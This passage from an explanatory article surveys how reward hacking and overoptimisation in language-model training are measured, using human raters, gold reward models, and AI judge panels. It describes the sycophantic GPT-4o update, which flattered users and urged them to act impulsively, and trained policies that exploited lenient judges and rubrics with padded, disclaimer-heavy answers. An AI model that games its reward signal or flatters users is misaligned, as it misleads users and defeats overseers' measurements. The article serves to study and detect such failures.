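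Overall grades had related problems. They correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether assertiveness raised the grades or good responses simply seemed more assertive. Raters also preferred longer responses, until the text became repetitive. A refusal to answer lowered the grade much more than a factual error did.

Different kinds of raters may also disagree systematically. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how experts and crowdworkers judged replies to people describing their troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts considered the reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way about these conversations.

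Averaging can hide a change when groups of raters want different things. If training makes a policy more deferential, its win rate might rise from 50% to 65% among half of the raters and fall from 50% to 35% among the other half, leaving the overall win rate at 50%. To allow analysis by group, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people across 22 groups defined by location, age, ethnicity and politics. Stiennon and colleagues warn that researchers' own labels are probably the wrong standard for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, and say that the people the model affects should help define good behaviour.

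### The GPT-4o release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

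Before the release, automated tests generally looked good, and A/B tests seemed to show that the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's release tests measured. OpenAI chose to follow the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

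This is evidence against using ordinary users as the reference and weaker evidence for using expert testers. The users in the A/B test came from the same population as those who gave the thumbs ratings and probably had the same liking for agreeable responses, so the reference shared a bias with the training signal, as with the copied summaries. The expert testers had spent much longer with the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave. But one success doesn't show that their unease is reliable, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine.

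OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches when such qualitative signals point to behaviour problems, even if A/B tests look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also acknowledged that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

### Better instructions and separate grades

Supporters of human references still defend them despite these criticisms, arguing that three minutes of a crowdworker's attention is a poor test of how well people can judge quality. Even Hosking and colleagues consider human evaluation necessary, and suggest using trained, properly rewarded raters and combining their judgements carefully.

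Instructions can greatly affect raters' judgements. In an experiment from *RubricBench* (2026), people chose between two responses using a rubric. They picked the response that the benchmark counts as better 92.0% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61.0% of the time with rubrics generated by a language model. An AI judge's accuracy fell similarly, from 83.0% to 54.0%. Poor criteria can therefore spoil a capable rater's judgements, as they seemed to with the instructions that ignored copying.

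Another remedy is to grade accuracy and style separately, so that a pleasant tone can't make up for a false claim. For some evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues used separate marks from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Their instructions capped the accuracy mark at 5 for any summary that included even a small detail absent from the post. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking raters to describe what is wrong with a response or to correct it. Raters may agree on what the faults are even when they disagree about which matters most.

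Even when raters grade each quality separately, one judgement can influence another. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that the model had written for a different request. The raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression had apparently affected the accuracy grade. Influence in the other direction can be useful. Raters who checked for specific errors first gave overall grades that were more closely related to those errors. For a reward-hacking check, it therefore seems sensible to have raters look for errors first, or to have different people grade accuracy.

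### How often experts agree

Experts can notice errors that other raters miss, but they still disagree about open-ended work. For *GDPval* (2025), people working in the relevant occupations compared pieces of professional work without knowing who or what had produced them. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, even though each comparison took over an hour on average. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

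*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives a similar figure for long research reports. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Researchers often adjust such figures for luck with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

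A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here κ was 0.43. It was higher for law (0.50) and science and technology (0.48) than for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35), as one would expect if experts agree more about claims they can verify.

Scores on an absolute scale can vary even more. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators graded the same responses to open-ended business cases, each using their own rubric. Only 46.7% of score pairs were within ten percentage points of each other, and on one case the scores ranged from 0% to 100%. The analysis covers just ten sets of responses, so the percentage is rough, but it shows why graders need a common rubric before anyone compares their averages.

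The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether responses to health questions met particular criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they split on 22.5% of the cases. That is less agreement than it sounds. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so two people answering at random in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time, which puts κ at roughly 0.37. (HealthBench's developers reported agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%, presumably from a different calculation.)

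Choosing the physicians more carefully would hardly have reduced their disagreement. Consistent differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 points. Matching the physician's speciality to the question had no detectable effect, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer specialities from the cases each physician graded, so they could have missed an effect. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that the match mattered in a small experiment on research reports, where experts whose field was only close to the topic were more willing to abandon their own judgement for an AI model's.

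Missing information did affect the physicians' agreement. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt left out context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medical question itself had no settled answer. Testers can therefore reduce disagreement by choosing prompts that contain the facts a judge needs, but only somewhat, since missing information explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the rest comes from lasting differences of opinion and how much from individual physicians being inconsistent.

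Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones, although part of this pattern follows automatically from how the researchers measured quality. Human judges should therefore detect a collapse like the one in the gymnastics summary much more easily than a slow decline from good advice to slightly worse advice.

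## The case for a larger reward model in place of people

Tracing how quality rises and falls during training takes very many human judgements, though a few are enough to spot a collapse. Estimating a win rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons. A curve with 20 such points needs 50,000, and each further reward model needs a new curve. Raters' mistakes raise the number further. Gao and colleagues say the expense of collecting human judgements is why researchers had often seen overoptimisation but had not carefully measured it.

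"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The researchers treated its scores as the ground truth and used it to label the comparisons on which they trained smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. A gold model can score any number of responses and always gives the same response the same score, so the measured gap between proxy and gold scores is exact except for chance in which prompts and responses the researchers sample.

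The argument for this method is that a small reward model trained on a large one's scores goes wrong in much the same way as a reward model trained on people's judgements, so the experiment can show how the errors grow under optimisation. The argument does not require the gold score to measure real quality.

### The original experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used the prompts and models of InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which had been trained on human choices. The policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the gold model scored both. The researchers always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred, however small the difference in scores. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, 10% of which they held out to test the proxies.

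They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, leaving out two smaller ones that did little better than chance. Then they optimised against each proxy, with best-of-n and with PPO, and scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model. They recentred all the scores and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

The paper gives the results for one riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and the proxy had 12 million.

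| n | Response with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

For a single prompt, the proxy score never falls as n grows, because adding responses to a pool can't lower its maximum, but the gold score jumps about. The gold score forms a smooth curve only when averaged over many prompts, and this average takes little effort to calculate when the judge is a model.

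### The two formulas and their peaks

For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. Gao and colleagues therefore define

d = √(KL divergence from the initial policy)

and describe the average gold score, R, with one formula for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and have separate values for each method. (This β is not the KL penalty coefficient from earlier sections.) In the best-of-n formula, α is the rate at which quality improves at the start, and β determines how quickly the improvement runs out.

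Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd

If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, values chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n of about 147.

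| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Going from 147 samples to 1,000 lowers quality by only 0.05 standard deviations, which a panel of human raters would struggle to detect. In this example, quality would return to its starting level at d = 4, or about 24 million samples.

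The conversion from nats to samples is approximate. Many papers, including the one by Gao and colleagues, treat the upper bound log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the two can be far apart. If a policy has only two possible responses, each with probability one half, the KL divergence of best-of-n from that policy can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include repeats, which is a reasonable assumption for long answers but not for answers of only a word or two.

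The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is a successful prediction, because a formula with two adjustable constants can fit many curves after the fact. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores well in a later experiment that went up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from small KL divergences to larger ones, but they had chosen it after seeing the full curves. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training.

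They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which rises almost linearly with d. Their formulas therefore predict quality but not the gap between the proxy and reference scores, so the proxy score still has to be measured.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores. In the best-of-n runs, α and β both changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so the researchers could predict the best achievable gold score for a given size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, but β fell as the proxies grew. For example, if α = 1, the peak formula implies that lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raise the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

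More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, although α and β changed less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the data made little difference. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons. Guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693.

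The policy's size made little difference, which is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and its proxy–gold gap was almost the same. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

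The researchers also varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. A penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. The penalty affected quality much as stopping the training early would, because the policy followed the same curve of quality against KL divergence but stopped earlier along it. If that holds generally, a developer who sets a penalty still has to know where quality peaks on that curve. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

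Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve quality or to damage it. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score. A peak at 4 nats with best-of-n is therefore little help in deciding when to stop a PPO run.

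### Noisy labels and groups of reward models

A gold model that labels every pair consistently doesn't reproduce the disagreement among human annotators. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the experiment with open models and, in half of their conditions, reversed 25% of the labels to match how often human annotators disagree. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the policy had 1.4 billion. For best-of-n, they generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring these 12.5 million responses took about 700 hours on an A100 chip, while people would have needed lifetimes to read them.

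The purpose was to test a remedy. The researchers trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

score = mean − λ × variance

Suppose four proxies score a response at 2 and the fifth, which has a flaw, scores it at 7. The mean is 3, the lowest score is 2, and with λ = 0.5 the penalised score is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. A rival response that all five score at 2.5 loses under the mean and wins under both cautious methods.

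Under best-of-n, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, with or without label noise, but the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy. Combining five proxies raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with using a single proxy. Under PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation on their own but needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to prevent it. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2 and ended with a clearly lower gold score, as one would expect if the penalty works mainly by stopping the policy early.

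Disagreement among the five proxies could reveal their errors because those errors came partly from random seeds and randomly reversed labels. If all the labels had contained the same bias, all five proxies would probably have learned it, and their agreement would not have been evidence of quality.

### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods train the policy on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The policy then contains an implicit reward, proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation still happens. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to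 summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of KL constraint. Instead of a gold model, they used GPT-4 to compare each summary with one written by a person, and took the policy's win rate as R.

Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, for all three methods. Under the loosest constraints, policies often did best after a quarter of a pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the best-of-n formula with an added constant, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than either formula.

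Policy size affected overoptimisation here, unlike in the original experiment. The smallest policy overoptimised almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to it. The two findings may be compatible, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

### Changing the gold model

A remedy that works with one gold model might depend on that model's peculiarities. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) checked for this by repeating an experiment with a different source of feedback.

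The background is a calculation in the paper by Gao and colleagues about retraining the reward model during a run. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, and α and β stay the same, the stages add up to

R = k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, two stages would raise the final score from 1.36 to about 2.3, though the formula must fail once the stages become very short. Normally each stage needs new labels. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that resemble what the current policy writes:

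weight = (current probability of A × current probability of B) / (initial probability of A × initial probability of B)

If one response has become three times as likely and the other twice as likely, the pair gets a weight of six. In practice, the weights vary so much that the researchers raise them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014.

With an 8-billion-parameter gold model and a 1-billion-parameter policy, their method beat the dataset's reference summaries 73.6% of the time, against 62.9% for ordinary PPO. They then had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supply both the training labels and the final judgements. The win rates were 70.4% and 57.0%, so the advantage didn't depend on one gold model. (The second comparison used one random seed.)

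An exact reference also helps show which part of a remedy works. After each stage, the method measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the initial one. In a set of single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The change therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain without reweighting, which is unsurprising when the weights are so close to one.

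In this robustness check, GPT-4.1 nano judged policies trained on its own labels, just as the gold model had. The check shows that the remedy works with two different judges, but not that a policy trained on one judge's labels would also score higher with the other.

### How far the data can take a policy

The original experiment left open how the amount of preference data limits useful optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling from a simple model. The true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. Then

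gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A budget of K nats allows choosing roughly the best of e^K responses, which gives the first term. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. This gives the second term. The ceiling is the smaller of the two terms.

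While K is smaller than the second term, the ceiling grows with √K, or d, which matches the initial straight line in the best-of-n formula. Once K exceeds the second term, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. With p = 1, raising M from a thousand labels to a million lifts the ceiling by only 38%, from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so a developer can't calculate a safe budget directly. For 100,000 comparisons, the second term is 12.2 nats if p is 1 and 7.6 nats if p is 0.01.

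To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A linear fit in log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment shows that returns diminish steeply but does little to establish the exact formula. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so part of the benefit may have come from more varied prompts. They leave human preferences to future work.

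### From the laboratory to a real training run

Critics can fairly object that this shows what divergence looks like in a laboratory but does not detect it in a real run. In the experiments, one model both labels the data and defines quality, so the only failure they can reveal is that a proxy copied the gold model badly. A real run can also fail because the labels do not reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and add that the results might not transfer because different reward models' errors may be correlated.

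For example, labellers preferred the summaries from the summariser that copied whole sentences, so a gold model trained on their choices would presumably have given those summaries high scores. The riddle is a smaller example, in which the gold model scored the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge, the usual answer, at 0.48. Adding label noise doesn't solve this problem. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, and in some runs Aouad and colleagues drew labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed about a third of them, mostly where the two scores were close. Neither kind of noise resembles a group of raters who all overlook errors in confident prose.

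The method is meant to test ways of detecting and preventing overoptimisation, which requires a case where the right answer is known. Disagreement within a group of proxies is one possible warning sign, and developers can calculate it in a real run without a gold model. In the noisy PPO runs by Coste and colleagues, the variance among the five proxies grew about two and a half times when the policy optimised their mean, but only about 20% when it optimised the penalised score, which also gave better final quality. Testing that signal at every step with human labels alone would have been very expensive.

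The formulas could also help a developer plan a human evaluation. The best-of-n formula has two unknown constants, so two measurements are enough to estimate the peak. If people put the gain at 0.75 when d = 1 and 0.94 when d = 1.5, the formula gives α = 1 and β = 0.25, with the peak at n = 147. But if the same two measurements came out at 0.72 and 0.96, the estimated peak would move to 7.6 nats, or about 5,200 samples. Errors of 0.03 or less would have changed the recommended n by a factor of 35, so a developer would need more points and many labels at each.

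The general shape seems to carry over. Human raters saw quality rise and then fall in the summarisation experiment before anyone used a gold model, and GPT-4's judgements show the same pattern. The position of the peak may not carry over, because it depends on constants that differ between proxies, datasets and methods.

A developer can also use a larger reward model as the reference in a real training run. It may be too slow to score every response but fast enough to score a few thousand at each checkpoint. Its scores are then no longer correct by definition, so its errors matter.

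Those errors are hard to rule out, as a recent study shows. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The model picked the story with more votes in 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its labels to train smaller AI judges, some of which reasoned before choosing while others answered at once. The judges that reasoned agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the judges that answered at once reached a higher peak rating from the gold model.

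The researchers say that this ranking depends on their gold model. They asked a different, larger model to compare the best stories from two of the eight settings. In 42 of 80 cases (52.5%), it chose the story from the judges that answered at once. The 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 63.1%, which is compatible with either no advantage or a substantial one. The 79% agreement doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns stories that people wrote.

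In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint had the same opening line. The gold model could not detect this repetition because it compared only two stories at a time, both written for the same prompt. Anyone reading ten of the stories in a row would have noticed it.

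## The case for stronger AI judges as the reference

An AI judge can also supply reference judgements without special training, and it can explain each verdict so that a person can check its reasoning. Supporters of this approach use two judges. A cheap one scores every response during training, and a stronger one, preferably from a different model family, grades a sample of them at intervals. The stronger judge should detect unmet criteria that the cheap one misses, and a judge from another family is less likely to share its blind spots.

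The price difference between training judges and reference judges is large. Yang and colleagues trained against GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference, which cost 20 times as much per token read and 25 times as much per token written. Developers are also trying to make training judges cheaper. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge built from a small model raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge raised it only to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long to judge.

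Other developers use better judges in training. *Judging the Judges* uses a group of AI judges as the reward and treats their disagreement as part of the training signal. This may well give a better proxy score, but the group can no longer serve as the reference, because the policy is trained to score well with it.

### A panel of three judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other training settings the same.

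Their reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which graded the same responses on the same rubrics with the same instructions. The reference score counted a criterion as met only if all three models judged that it was.

The audits needed relatively few grades. In the medical runs, the policy made five passes through 12,519 prompts and wrote 16 responses to each prompt per pass, so the training judge graded about a million responses. The panel graded responses to 300 prompts every 25 steps, which came to about 18,000 grades across its three judges. If each panel grade cost 20 times as much as a training grade, the audits would add about 36% to the cost of grading, while training on the more expensive judge would multiply that cost by 20.

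Before training, the researchers compared candidate judges with the panel's majority verdict on the initial policy's responses:

| Training judge | Subject | Agreed with panel | Accepted, panel rejected | Rejected, panel accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
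| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Agreement of 83% still allows a large share of acceptances to be wrong, because it is measured over all criteria and the initial policy met few of them. In medicine, the policy met about 29% of them by the panel's grades. GPT-4o-mini would then have accepted about 33% of the criteria (29 − 6.8 + 10.3), and nearly a third of those acceptances would have been wrong by the panel's standard. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation puts the share of wrong acceptances at about 16%.

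With the weak judge, the training score rose until the end of each run. The reference score in medicine rose from 24.6% to about 37.9%, then fell to 36.0% by step 450. In science it rose from 30.2% to 35.7% and ended at 35.3%. The training and reference scores therefore diverged mostly because the reference score stopped rising, and its slight fall added very little. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close.

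### The exploitation rate

A gap between two judges includes mistakes that the training judge was already making about the initial policy. To see what training was adding, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it at one checkpoint after rejecting it, for the same prompt, at the checkpoint 25 steps earlier. They then calculated

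exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 40. The three panel judges unanimously accept criteria totaling 10, unanimously reject criteria totaling 26, and split on the remaining 4. The exploitation rate is 26/40, or 65%. Criteria that split the panel stay in the denominator but don't count as exploited, so the rate is lower than a majority vote would give.

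| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The researchers conclude that a stronger training judge reduces hacking without eliminating it. In the medical data, the strong judge's rate of 15–21% is close to the 16% of accepted criteria that were probably wrong before training began, so much of it may be ordinary grading error that the policy never learned to exploit. The weak judge's rate was more than twice its starting error of about a third.

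Part of the rise could come from how the measure counts credits. The policy writes a new response at every checkpoint, so a borderline criterion can lose credit and regain it several times, each time counting as new. A criterion that the policy has reliably learned to meet usually counts once. As learning slows, borderline criteria should make up more of the new credits, so the rate could rise even if the policy had found no new exploits. The flat rates under the strong judge are some evidence against this, but that policy was still improving late in training and therefore earning genuine new credits.

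Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained against the weak judge in medicine, gave almost the same result. For both, the share of bad credit among new credits started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies earned higher reference scores, so they wrote better answers, but this share grew just as much.

HealthBench, whose medical rubrics physicians wrote, provides a check that involves neither the training judge nor the panel. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to grade responses to the same 1,000 HealthBench prompts throughout both medical runs:

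| Step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

Under the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper gives a quarter, but the loss calculated from its published scores is 19%). This fall of 1.5 points is small for 1,000 prompts and a single training run. The difference between the runs is more convincing, because it grew from one point at step 200 to almost four at step 450.

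Computing the exploitation rate requires three frontier-model grades for every response at every checkpoint. The same paper therefore proposes a label-free signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities.

### How the training judges went wrong

Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 newly credited criteria. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described how the training judge had failed, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds:

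- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things and the response contains only some of them. For example, a response names the right drug but not the dose, when the criterion asks for both.
- **Credit for something unstated (34.6%).** The judge infers a claim that the response never makes. It might decide that advice to "seek help if symptoms worsen" covers a criterion about calling an ambulance for chest pain.
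- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The response mentions the right topic or a related idea and the judge accepts it as the specific claim. A general remark about kidney function might earn credit for a criterion about adjusting a dose.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and both subjects, and they hardly changed during training. The researchers think this reflects a general difficulty in grading with rubrics. It could also reflect the analysis, since a single model, GPT-5.4, wrote all the descriptions. GPT-5.4 was also a member of the panel, and it was told to explain why the training judge "was fooled". The analysis could not find cases where the training judge was right and the panel was wrong.

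A policy can easily exploit these errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic graders and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, because the policy can't do anything to make them happen. But if a judge accepts any mention of the right topic, the policy can earn credit every time by mentioning more topics. In one experiment they describe, a grader that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced a model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%.

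### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

A judge could apply every criterion correctly and still reward bad answers, if the rubric leaves out something that matters. Comparing two judges on the same rubric can't reveal this, because both of them ignore whatever the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore made another comparison, in which they kept the panel and took away the rubric:

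| What differs | What stays the same | What a gap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge or panel | Responses and rubric | The training judge accepts unmet criteria |
| Panel with or without the rubric | Responses and judges | The rubric omits or misweights part of quality |

They took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its final responses with the initial policy's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the initial policy on 78.4%. They also rated both sets of responses from 1 to 7:

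| Quality | Initial policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight was on things a response should contain, such as a named symptom, a disclaimer or a particular fact, and under 9% on things it should avoid, such as false statements. A policy can therefore earn most of the credit by adding material. Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the share of credit earned for safety disclaimers rose from 26% to 60%, while credit for avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

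The same policies showed a milder version of the conflict on HealthBench, where about 22% of the rubric weight is on things to avoid. The panel's overall rating without the rubric fell by 0.24 points there, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. The prompts differ as well as the rubrics, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The result is somewhat weaker because the judges who scored without a rubric still had criteria to follow. Their instructions were to score conciseness, count false claims, and mark a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. These criteria happened to penalise what the trained policy had learned to do, so judges without such guidance might have preferred the initial policy less often.

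It is also unclear how much less reliable the responses became, because they contained more false claims but also more claims altogether. When a prompt's responses met more of the content criteria, the number of false claims tended to rise (a correlation of 0.20), while the share of claims that were false stayed about the same (a correlation of −0.01). Some patients would prefer a short answer with one error to a long answer with three, and others would want the fuller coverage. The study shows that the rubric and the panel's overall opinion conflict, but not which of them people would agree with, because nobody asked doctors or patients to compare these responses.

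The two faults need different remedies. A developer can replace a faulty judge with a better one, but a better judge will apply a faulty rubric more faithfully. The harm from the two faults can also add up. GPT-5.4, acting as the only judge, compared all four trained policies with the policy they started from, again without a rubric, and rated all four worse overall. Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the loss from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The rubric probably caused most of the remaining loss.

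Judging without a rubric doesn't always reverse a result. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tests whether its authors had "game[d] our own referee" by having judges rate answers from 1 to 10 without seeing the training rubric. The improvement held on all three independent measures. One judge was Mistral-7B, a small model from a different family, so it was independent of the training judge but not obviously more capable.

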